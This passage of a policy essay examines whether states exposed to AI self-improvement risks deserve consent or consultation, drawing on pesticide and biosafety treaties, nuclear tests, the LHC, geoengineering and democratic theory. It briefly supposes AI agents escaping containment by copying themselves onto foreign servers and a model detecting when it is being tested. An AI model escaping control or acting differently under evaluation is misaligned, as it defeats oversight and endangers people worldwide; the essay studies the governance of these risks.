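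This limit makes the right of refusal much easier for governments to accept. If Kenya refuses a pesticide, it decides only what happens on its own territory. The exporter loses a customer, and Uganda can still buy the product. At Lac Lanoux, by contrast, Spain asked for the power to stop France from building on French territory.

Lithuania could refuse to buy electricity from the Belarusian nuclear plant at Ostrovets, but it could not refuse the fallout from an accident there.

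### Model weights, services and research

Consent to entry fits AI best when a developer sends a model to a particular country. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. If an American company wanted to install a powerful model in a Nairobi data centre, there would be an exporter, an importer and an identifiable item, as with a drum of chemicals. Kenya could ask for test results, set security conditions and refuse if either were inadequate. Cartagena's rule that a country can change its decision in light of new scientific information would also be useful, since developers keep discovering new capabilities in their models after release. Kenya would have to insist on a way to check that the data centre had deleted the weights if it withdrew consent, because a copy is much easier to hide than a shipment of waste.

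The procedure could also cover a service that runs on computers abroad, because a country can require the provider to get permission before offering it to the public. Italy came close to this in 2023, when an order from its privacy regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about a month until the company made changes. Determined users can get around a block, but most businesses and public bodies won't.

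The Cartagena Protocol's 270-day period for deciding on an import would be too slow for AI. But an importing country could approve a class of models in advance, as the protocol allows for organisms, and ask for a full review only when a new model crossed a capability threshold.

Even a prompt refusal would mainly protect Kenya from what people and companies there did with the model. It wouldn't stop attacks by an AI agent running on a server in Virginia, or by a criminal using the model in a country that had accepted it. Refusal could even leave Kenya more exposed. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and a country that had refused such a model would have to rely on others to find the flaws in its systems.

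Open weights are even harder to cover with a consent rule, because there is no single importer to ask and no shipment to stop. A country could forbid its own people to use the model, but not anyone else.

Research inside a foreign data centre fits these treaties worst, because nothing is supposed to cross the border. The Cartagena Protocol even lets a laboratory import a modified organism without the consent procedure if the organism will stay in "contained use" that meets the importing country's standards. Contained use means work inside a facility with measures that "effectively limit" the organism's contact with the outside world. An AI developer would naturally claim that its internal research is contained too.

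The word "effectively" would give other governments grounds to object. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have struggled to describe its systems as effectively contained. An AI treaty could let research proceed without foreign involvement as long as independent inspectors confirmed that containment worked, and require consultation with other states whenever they could not. That would fall well short of requiring consent, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

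Governments that control access to a large market could also use it to influence research elsewhere. If the European Union admitted only models whose developers kept people in charge of the research, American companies would have a good reason to comply. Basel uses trade similarly, barring members from exchanging hazardous waste with non-members unless a separate agreement protects the environment equally well. But this pressure depends on developers wanting to sell in that market. It would have much less effect on a government pursuing self-improvement for military advantage, or on a company that kept its best models for its own use.

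### Does an unstoppable risk call for consent at the source?

A defender of exposed states could argue that these difficulties justify a stronger right. Consent treaties let a country keep out a danger by refusing it entry. If a country can't keep out escaped AI agents, it can only usefully refuse before the risky research begins. Without a right to refuse then, the states least able to defend themselves would have the fewest rights. Kenya, for example, could turn away a shipment of pesticide but would have no say over a risk to every hospital in the country.

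The argument for putting safeguards where the research is done is convincing, because border controls can't do much about loss of control. But it doesn't follow that the right to refuse entry should become a right to refuse research. When Kenya refuses a pesticide, other countries can still make their own choice. If Kenya could refuse an American research project, it would also be choosing for Nigeria, whose government wants more AI. With some 190 states able to do the same, at least one refusal would be close to certain. If the United States goes ahead, it imposes a risk on countries that don't want it, but a veto would deny benefits to countries that want them.

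The danger is also less certain than in an ordinary consent case, because a ship carrying hazardous waste will arrive unless somebody stops it, while AI agents in a data centre may never escape. This difference matters less as the probability or scale of the harm grows. If independent experts put the chance of a disastrous escape at one in three, calling it an accident rather than an export would be a poor reason to deny other countries a say. If they put it at one in ten thousand, inspection and a duty to warn look more proportionate than requiring consent.

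The Cartagena Protocol covers organisms that can reproduce and spread on their own, but it requires consent only for deliberate exports. For accidental spread, it relies on prevention, warning and consultation. These terms show what states would accept in 2000, which isn't necessarily what they owed one another. Still, an AI treaty would need the support of many of the same governments, and requiring states to get foreign consent for research at home would demand more of them than Cartagena did.

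### Gene drives and deliberate spread

Gene drives make it harder to distinguish an export from an accident. An organism normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, often to nearly all of them, so the gene can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, by reducing their numbers or making them unable to carry the parasite. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a release in Burkina Faso could eventually change the mosquitoes in Mali and Ghana.

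Cartagena requires consent before the first "intentional transboundary movement" of an organism for release in another member state. On one reading, if Burkina Faso releases insects designed to spread, knowing that they will cross the border, it intends the crossing. Neighbours such as Mali would then have to agree before the release, and their silence would not count as agreement.

On the other reading, mosquitoes are exported only if someone sends them to Mali, so those that fly there don't count. Burkina Faso would then have to take measures to prevent the crossing, which makes little sense for an insect that is meant to spread. It would have to warn Mali only if significant harm was likely, and a government that expected the release to save lives might conclude that it didn't have to. The first reading is better, because it would be strange if a company needed Mali's permission to send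 one box of mosquitoes by lorry but a government could release millions that would fly there without asking.

The case against requiring consent is that one reluctant government could delay a remedy for the whole region, where malaria kills most of its roughly 600,000 victims a year, mainly young children. Opponents of gene drives answer that a mistake might be impossible to reverse and that nobody should take that risk on a neighbour's behalf. In 2018 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena's parent treaty, declined to impose the moratorium that campaigners wanted. They asked governments to assess each proposed release separately and, where appropriate, to seek the consent or involvement of the indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect. They didn't settle whether neighbouring states must agree.

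Consent is more workable for gene-drive mosquitoes than for AI research, for two reasons. The mosquitoes can live only in certain countries, so Burkina Faso would need to ask only the countries in its region. Biologists have also proposed drives that die out after a number of generations. If these work, a country could try one locally while its neighbours could still refuse to be exposed to it, much as reliable containment would let AI research continue without exposing everyone else.

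Most AI self-improvement is more like breeding gene-drive mosquitoes in a secure laboratory than like releasing them. The developer wants to keep its agents inside, so the natural duties are containment, inspection and a quick warning if they get out. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities is much closer to a release, because the developer deliberately makes the model available everywhere and can't recall it. Other countries have a stronger claim to be asked for consent to this than to any other decision AI developers make. But consent would be harder to manage than it is for mosquitoes, because publication affects every country at once rather than a limited number of neighbours.

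## Were other countries asked before earlier activities that put them all at risk?

The treaties on prior informed consent cover goods that enter one country at a time. Some earlier activities are more like AI self-improvement because they endangered, or seemed to endanger, many countries at once, even though no goods were sent to them. States have tested nuclear weapons, built a giant particle collider and blown up satellites, and scientists have tried to test ways of dimming sunlight. In each case, someone estimated the risk and decided whom to tell.

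### Setting fire to the air

While designing the first atomic bomb, American physicists wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, fusion could spread around the planet. They calculated that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, and tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

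A secret report written the next year made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that energy losses exceeded the gains. But the report acknowledged that its argument was complex, had little experimental basis and needed more work. Later calculations ruled the danger out.

Wartime secrecy prevented anyone from asking other countries about the test. A 1943 agreement did require Britain's consent before the United States used the bomb against anyone else, but Britain had this right as a partner in the research, not as a country that the test might burn.

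Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist, raised a similar worry in 1946 about exploding a bomb under water. He knew little nuclear physics and was wrong about the water. But he also warned that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. This was a fair criticism, because the people who calculated the risk worked for the programme that wanted the test, and no outsider could check their work.

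The risk from fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters, was also studied in secret. The classified report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air worldwide.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under UN supervision. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, though planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout sickened people on Rongelap, 110 miles away, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September, possibly from the radiation.

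The American government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. It had marked out a danger area to keep spies away rather than to protect anyone's health, and the fishing boat was 14 miles outside it. Even after the crew fell ill, American specialists refused for security reasons to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. An AI developer would be doing the same if it refused to tell a Kenyan hospital what an escaped agent could do because the answer might reveal how the company had trained it.

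In April the Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests or, failing that, to ensure proper precautions and compensation. The Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee, which wrote the petition, pointed out that islanders had already lost their homes on two atolls because of the tests, and that everyone was now wondering "Where next?"

India wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on whether US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands were legal, and wanted no more tests until it had. The Trusteeship Council, the UN body responsible for trust territories, rejected India's proposal. Gerig told a State Department colleague in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* that only India and Syria had voted for its main paragraphs. The Council instead recommended that the United States take precautions if it considered more tests necessary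 for world peace and security. Hansard (1954), the record of the British parliament, lists the nine states that voted for this recommendation, including the United States, Britain, France, Australia and New Zealand.

Two years later, in 1956, the islanders told a UN Visiting Mission that they had received official notice of further tests, and they repeated their objections. They had no power to change the plan, and the tests went ahead.

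Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for all countries to suspend nuclear testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, which could break such an agreement and catch up. People make almost the same argument today against slowing AI research. Despite the Joint Chiefs' objection, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963, nine years after Castle Bravo, to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Worldwide protest helped bring this about, but the countries that did the testing negotiated the terms.

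### Australia and New Zealand against France

France didn't sign the 1963 treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Pacific territories. Australia and New Zealand sued France over the tests in 1973. But in 1954 both had voted to let American tests continue, and Australia had hosted British ones, so their governments evidently minded fallout less when it came from an ally.

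Australia made one of the clearest claims to a right of consent in court when it challenged France's nuclear tests. According to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. It also complained that France had refused to disclose the dates or expected size of the explosions.

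France replied that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health. It said that without proven damage it had broken no rule, and that it couldn't see which legal limit on pollution Australia had in mind.

Both positions go too far. If any unwanted particle violates sovereignty, almost every power station near a border is illegal. Requiring proven damage would be useless against an AI disaster, because a state could impose any risk it liked until the harm was done. The no-harm rule, as the judges later developed it, lies between the two because it covers risk, but only of significant harm.

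The International Court of Justice ruled by eight votes to six that, while Australia's case continued, France should avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australia. The Court made this order without deciding whether the tests were legal, because Australia might later be able to prove irreparable damage. France maintained that the Court had no jurisdiction over its national defence, stayed away from the hearings and carried out two more series of tests (International Court of Justice, 1974).

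France then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the International Court of Justice found that this left the two claims without a purpose (*Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*). It never ruled on whether France had needed Australia's consent.

Australia got most of what it wanted anyway, but only once France could test underground, which let it stop atmospheric tests while continuing to develop nuclear weapons. States exposed to the risks of AI self-improvement may likewise find it easier to persuade a developer to contain its research than to abandon it.

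### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, a European research organisation, owns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies. Before the collider started up in 2008, critics feared that it could create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth.

CERN's management commissioned a safety review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth all the time:

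- More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes, and the Earth is still here.
- The comparison isn't exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a black hole made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay.
- Very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, would stop even the fast ones. These stars have survived for a very long time, so such black holes must be harmless, if they exist at all.

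This is a strong argument, partly because it depends on observations that anyone can check, but CERN needed several attempts to reach it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists' assurances from 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken. A 2003 report then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which nobody had observed, and the 2008 work added further arguments for safety. Governments that have to take a developer's safety case on trust should be worried that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

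CERN had 20 member states at the time. Each had one vote on the CERN Council, and most decisions needed only a simple majority, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009). So even Germany couldn't have stopped the LHC alone. The United States was an observer without a vote, and most countries had no role at all, although a black hole would have destroyed them too. No government appears to have objected. The published review may have reassured some, and others probably never considered the question.

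The objections came from individuals, who took them to court:

- Swiss judges dismissed a case because CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland.
- The European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the launch, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.
- A judge in Hawaii accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but found that she had no jurisdiction. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the appeal judges added that a speculative fear wasn't enough to sue over, and that the United States had no control over CERN.

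Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) also rejected a complaint, but it held that current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic outcome before a research project goes ahead. If experts can't fully exclude a plausible route to such an outcome, the state must take precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part. But the state doesn't have to refute every warning. The complainant lost because the critics claimed only that nobody had disproved their theories, while most physicists considered those theories refuted.

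AI self-improvement would be less likely to pass this test, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic themselves told the Security Council about the danger. A government that funded or ran the research would be in a particularly weak position. However, the German judges decided only what Germany owed to people protected by its constitution, not to other states.

John Ellis, who co-wrote the review, joked before the launch that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working. Johnson objects that this would have proved little, because in some of the feared scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for a long time. For the same reason, a first month without visible harm from a new AI model is weak evidence that it is safe, especially if the model can detect when people are testing it.

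### Dimming sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with a haze of fine particles in the stratosphere. One country could do this alone, and it would affect temperatures and rainfall everywhere. Experiments to date have been far too small to affect the global climate, so the disputes have been about where the research might lead.

Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that the researchers hadn't consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Swedish environmental groups agreed. The project's own advisory committee recommended a pause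 to consult the public, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024, having released no particles.

The flight itself would have endangered nobody, yet it is the only one of these activities that objectors stopped before it began. They succeeded because Harvard needed a Swedish launch site and the Saami had influence over the organisations hosting the work. People living near a proposed data centre have similar influence today. A full-scale scheme could disrupt the monsoon in Bangladesh, but people there had no such influence over the flight.

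In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons from Baja California carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. Mexico found out about the experiment only afterwards. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, and complained that the company had given no notice and had no consent from the government or nearby communities. Because the launch took place in Mexico, the government's claim rested on ordinary control over its own territory, which wouldn't have allowed it to stop the same launch from Nevada.

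UN members haven't agreed on what to do about the larger danger from geoengineering. In 2019 Switzerland proposed an international assessment, but withdrew the plan after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 it proposed a group of experts. This failed too, partly because African governments wanted a commitment not to use the technology and feared that more study would make it respectable. Talks on AI could easily stall over a similar split between countries that want a say in how the research proceeds and countries that want no such research.

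Research has continued in the meantime. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. It promised to assess the environmental effects and consult local communities before the experiments, but gave foreign governments no right to block them. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, raised $60 million that year and hoped to start outdoor tests in 2026. African environment ministers again called for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and Florida banned it within the state.

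A better precedent is a 1975 agreement on weather modification, in which the United States and Canada agreed to notify each other before activities such as cloud seeding near their border, and to consult on request. This shows that the United States has agreed to give prior notice of its use of an experimental technology, although only to one neighbour, which could use the same technology in ways that affect the United States.

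### Satellites and Article IX

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead with any activity in space that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful activities there. This duty also covers activities planned by the state's nationals, including companies. If the state doesn't consult, another state with the same concern can request consultations. The United States, China, Russia and India have all joined the treaty.

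States had recently seen why such a rule might be useful. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first.

Countries have since tested weapons by destroying their own satellites, which can leave debris that threatens everyone else's:

- In January 2007 China destroyed an old weather satellite without consulting anyone. The explosion left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades.
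- In February 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite. It told other governments about a week beforehand, but said that Article IX didn't require this because it expected no harmful interference. The satellite was so low that most of the debris soon fell back to Earth.
- In March 2019 India carried out a test at low altitude without prior consultation.
- In November 2021 a Russian test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

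Other governments protested, especially in 2007 and 2021, but no state appears to have formally requested consultations under Article IX. The article's main weakness is that the duty to consult depends on what the state planning the test has reason to believe, and in practice that state judges this for itself. Britain used similar reasoning when it notified no other country about the Hinkley Point nuclear plant. An AI treaty with the same wording would let a developer's government avoid consultation by declaring the research safe, which is another reason to rely on a capability threshold.

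After the Russian test, the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on every state to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Most states evidently preferred banning such tests to holding a meeting before each one.

### State practice and what was owed

No government in these cases sought the consent of every exposed state. Governments sometimes gave notice, as the United States did in 2008, and occasionally agreed to consult. This is strong evidence against a customary right to refuse, and it also weakens the case for a duty to consult. The United States denied in 2008 that it was required to notify anyone, and it described the $2 million it paid Japan after the 1954 tests as *ex gratia*, meaning a gift rather than payment of a legal debt.

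But states' frequent failure to ask doesn't show that they had no duty to. France ignored the Court's order, but that doesn't set a precedent for ignoring later orders. Much of the nuclear testing also took place before the modern rules on assessment and notification had developed. Silence is also poor evidence of acceptance. In 1945, countries couldn't object to a danger they hadn't heard of, and the Marshall Islanders were ruled by the government that was bombing their islands.

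A good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. The first nuclear test didn't ignite the atmosphere and the LHC didn't destroy the Earth, but if either had happened, nobody would have survived to record the failure. The physicists may well have been right to go ahead. That depends on how good their reasons were beforehand and on whether they were entitled to decide for everyone else, which is an ethical question that we can't answer from state practice.

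### How AI self-improvement differs

AI self-improvement is worth far more commercially than any of these activities. Neither the LHC nor destroying a satellite produces anything to sell. AI developers would therefore lose more money from a delay and be more tempted to hide their work. But states exposed to the risk can threaten to keep AI products out of their markets. Australia had no such leverage over French nuclear tests because it wasn't buying the bombs.

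AI self-improvement is also much easier to hide. Australia detected fallout on its own territory, and radar can track debris from a satellite. A developer can hand its research over to AI agents without any sign that Kenya could detect, so Kenya might not know there was anything to object to. Notification therefore matters more for AI than for nuclear tests, but is also harder to enforce. CERN's published safety review shows that openness is possible, though CERN had no competitor that could use the contents to build a rival machine first.

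Only a few governments could test nuclear weapons or destroy satellites, and there is only one LHC. Several companies in the United States and China are working on advanced AI, and a commitment by one of them does little if the others carry on. Still, there are far fewer of them than there are states exposed to the risk. The 1963 treaty began with three governments that didn't trust each other, and they could accept it partly because each could detect most of the tests it banned. Governments would need a comparable way to check on AI research.

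The most important difference may be whether later protests can still help. France could stop its nuclear tests but couldn't remove the fallout already released. Particles put into the stratosphere to cool the planet settle within a year or two, but suddenly ending a large programme would cause rapid warming. An AI developer can stop a training run, but perhaps not agents that have already copied themselves onto servers abroad. Protests after the damage helped end atmospheric testing because each bomb did limited harm and further tests could still be prevented. If the first serious loss of control over AI could be permanent, exposed states would need to be heard before it happened.

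## Are people exposed to a risk owed a say in it, and can states speak for them?

States have rarely asked each other before taking risks that endangered the whole world, but that doesn't settle whether they should have. The usual moral argument that they should have starts from the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, gave it its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl saw that this could lead to strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there ought to vote in American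 elections because the results mattered so much to them.

### Votes for everyone

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, takes the friend's suggestion seriously. As Song (2012) explains in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Goodin argues that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who gets to vote. Suppose Americans vote on whether developers may hand their research over to AI agents. Kenyans are endangered only if the vote is yes, so nobody can tell until it is over whether they should have had a vote. Goodin would therefore include everyone whom any outcome might affect, on "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot", which gives practically everyone in the world a vote on everything.

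Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that voting with one's neighbours used to make sense because dealings with them were more frequent, varied, deep and certain than dealings with anyone else. Now that people affect each other at great distances, the same reasons favour giving some foreigners a vote. He accepts that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that affect them, much as federal systems divide up powers. This limited vote is far more plausible than a vote on everything. It would give Kenyans a say in whether American developers may automate AI research, but not in American school budgets.

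AI self-improvement only partly fits this second argument. A disaster would affect Kenyans deeply, but it would be neither frequent nor certain. The first argument is too broad, because any possible effect counts under it, whether the chance of disaster is one in three or one in a billion. Any workable version needs a minimum level of risk, such as the one the International Law Commission uses for its duty to notify.

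A say needn't be a vote. Fung and Gray also count a right to speak before a council, or a rule that makes decision-makers review how their decisions affect others, though these give people less influence. They illustrate the lack of any such right with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas starts cooling the planet by firing sulphur into the sky. Countries that stand to lose from this send spies, and one sends soldiers. The plot is fanciful, but a state with no lawful way to be heard about a rival's AI would also be tempted to use spies or force.

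### Votes only for people under the law

Many democratic theorists accept the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote only to people a government coerces by giving them orders and threatening to punish disobedience. Coercion makes one person serve another's will, so it needs a justification that merely affecting someone doesn't. At first sight, the principle gives states exposed to a risk no say in it. An American licence for automated AI research wouldn't require Kenyans to do anything. If an AI agent then escaped and shut down a hospital in Nairobi, it would harm the patients, but the American government would not have coerced them.

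Whom the principle covers depends on its wording, and Andrić (2020) quotes several versions. Claudio López-Guerra's covers people who live permanently under a state's laws, which excludes nearly all foreigners. Ludvig Beckman's covers anyone whom a legal rule binds. This includes many foreigners because, as Goodin points out, states claim the right to prosecute people abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) applies the principle to border controls and argues that a state must justify them democratically both to its own citizens and to the foreigners it threatens to keep out.

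Applied to AI, the wider version would oddly give a Kenyan a say in the American law against stealing AI models, because it threatens her with prison, but no say in a decision to build a model that might kill her. The principle may well explain who should vote on laws, but it doesn't deal with people who endanger others without commanding them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even its best version has serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

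Song rejects both principles as the main basis for deciding who votes. Democracy depends on political equality, and on enough solidarity for people to listen to each other and accept defeat. She thinks a territorial state can provide these conditions but a worldwide electorate can't. This is a good reason not to hold global votes on American AI policy, but it hardly counts against giving foreigners a hearing. Song mentions a proposal by the political theorist David Miller that foreigners could send representatives to a government's legislature before it makes a decision that might coerce them. She objects that this gives too little to people with an equal claim. Anyone who doubts that the claim is equal can still accept Miller's proposal, which is very close to consultation.

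Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that theorists have focused too narrowly on who belongs to the deciding body, when it also matters where its decisions apply and which issues it may take up. An exposed state could ask for a say only over AI research that could cause a disaster abroad, which is far less than Dahl's friend asked for.

### Fair consideration without a say

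The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known objection to the all-affected principle. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz 2024) extends the point to organisations such as Harvard, which rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. Harvard must not discriminate against applicants, but they have no right to a say in whom it admits. In Stilz's view, people affected by a decision have a claim to fair consideration, and sometimes to limits on what others may do to them, but not to a share in the decision.

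In one of her examples, factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If the two countries vote together on emission limits, 30 million Peruvians can outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep polluting. The Bolivians might do better with an international commission that heard their case and let them appeal, but gave them no vote. A worldwide majority that wanted the economic gains from AI could likewise vote to let a dangerous project proceed, and taking part in the vote would not make Barbados any safer.

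Stilz's argument does little to help a state of origin, though. She holds that a self-governing people may not make decisions that significantly harm others, and suggests that international courts or oversight bodies could enforce this limit. Endangering foreign hospitals could cause significant harm in a way that turning down a suitor does not.

An oversight body might not be able to give exposed people fair consideration without asking them. With air pollution it mostly could, since doctors can measure the damage. With AI, specialists disagree about the probability of disaster, and they can't work out how much risk a Kenyan should accept for better medicine, because that depends on what Kenyans value. So even if nobody abroad has a right to vote, fair consideration seems to require something like consultation, though not consent.

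Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any single principle can settle who should decide, because the answer depends on what the decision is for and on what is feasible. As an Italian living in Britain, she had no vote in 2016 on either Brexit or the American presidency. The presidency probably mattered more to her, but she felt more aggrieved about Brexit. One reason was that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for an American president is impracticable. A global referendum before each training run would also be impracticable, but notifying other governments would be feasible, so the United States couldn't cite impracticability as a reason for not telling them.

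### When may one person endanger another?

Theories about voting don't explain how much danger people may impose on each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI project carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten everywhere. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the disaster would kill about 820 million, and each person would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in it.

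In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to do risky things to others as long as they pay for any harm. Part of his answer is that if anyone could injure you for a price, you would live in fear even if nobody ever did, and nobody would compensate you for that fear. He also objects that compensation covering only the loss leaves all the profit with the person who caused it, who might have had to share it if they had needed permission first. But Nozick recognises that getting everyone's agreement in advance can be practically impossible, and that banning every act with some chance of harm would leave people unable to do much.

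Compensating victims afterward can't work in the example. At $1 million for each death, a developer would owe $820 trillion, roughly seven times what the world economy produces in a year, and the victims couldn't collect it. A developer could instead pay people in advance for the risk. At the same price, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death comes to $1,000 a person, or $8.2 trillion in all. No AI company could afford that either, so a company that went ahead would impose a risk on everyone else that it couldn't pay for.

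Nozick also thinks that people who ban a risky activity can owe compensation to those they stop. A society that forbids an epileptic to drive should help pay for other transport, although it needn't compensate anyone for a ban on playing Russian roulette on strangers. AI research partly resembles both activities. To the extent that it is ordinary, useful work, states that are exposed to its risks and want it to slow down should expect to share the cost of slowing it.

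Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions. This right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all gain from being able to drive and follow the same rules.

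AI self-improvement doesn't yet seem to meet Hansson's test for Kenyans. They face a risk from American research but run no comparable project, and the United States has offered to share the benefits only with allies and partners. The test could still allow the research if developers everywhere followed common safety rules and enough of the gains reached Kenya. It doesn't require the agreement of every person exposed to the risk, because that requirement would also rule out driving.

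Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, an approach T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). They compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. A Kenyan could reasonably reject a principle that let states risk foreigners' lives whenever their own people stood to gain, since she would face the danger for someone else's benefit. But if the principle required every exposed person's agreement, a patient waiting for a new drug could reject it because he might die if one stranger refused. A duty to take precautions, tell exposed people about the risk and listen to what they say is much harder to reject. It would delay the developer's work and require it to give up some secrecy, but it could save the lives of the people exposed.

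Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint. Some judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, so the Kenyan's complaint is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. That is still ten times the yearly limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), for the risk industry imposes on a member of the public. Others judge it by what the victims would lose, however unlikely the loss was for each of them. This gives disasters more weight, but it makes some good policies hard to defend, such as vaccinating a million children against a serious illness when the vaccine will kill one of them.

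### What a national government leaves out

The same example shows why exposed people might not want to leave the decision to the state of origin. The expected number of deaths, the toll multiplied by its probability, is 8.2 million. If the state of origin had 340 million people, about as many as the United States, only 0.34 million of those expected deaths would be among its own people.

Suppose the project's benefits all stay in that state and are worth as much as saving one million lives. A government that counted only its own people would compare those one million lives with 0.34 million and go ahead, but if it counted everyone, it would compare them with 8.2 million and refuse.

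The highest risk each government would accept is the benefit divided by the number of deaths it counts if the disaster happens. The first government counts 34 million deaths and accepts a risk of up to 2.9%, while the second counts 820 million and accepts only 0.12%. The first therefore tolerates about 24 times as much risk. This ratio is the world's population divided by the state's, so it doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. The incentive is even worse for a smaller state of origin. The ratio would be about 120 for Britain and about 6 for China.

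The gap narrows as more of the benefits go abroad:

| Share of the benefits that stays at home | Risk tolerated by a government counting only its own people, compared with one counting everyone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24 times as high |
| 50% | 12 times as high |
| 25% | 6 times as high |
| 4% | about the same |

A state can share its gains in two ways. If it gives away half of a fixed gain, the project is worth less to it, so the highest risk it will accept falls from 2.9% to about 1.5%. But if other countries can use a new drug without leaving less for patients at home, the state's limit stays at 2.9%, while a higher risk becomes worthwhile for the world as a whole. Many of the gains from AI are of this second kind, since a discovery doesn't run out when more people use it. Sharing them therefore benefits other countries but doesn't make the state more careful.

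The calculation assumes that a government gives no weight to foreigners, but most governments give them some. It also treats 820 million deaths in one disaster as no worse than the same number in separate accidents. This understates the harm, because a disaster on that scale could destroy much of what the survivors depend on.

Even an equal split of the benefits wouldn't amount to consent. The people who get the new drugs may not be the people who die, and no one can opt out of the risk from an escaped AI agent the way they can refuse a drug. The state of origin would also be deciding alone how much everyone else's safety is worth, much like Nozick's risk-taker, who sets the price himself.

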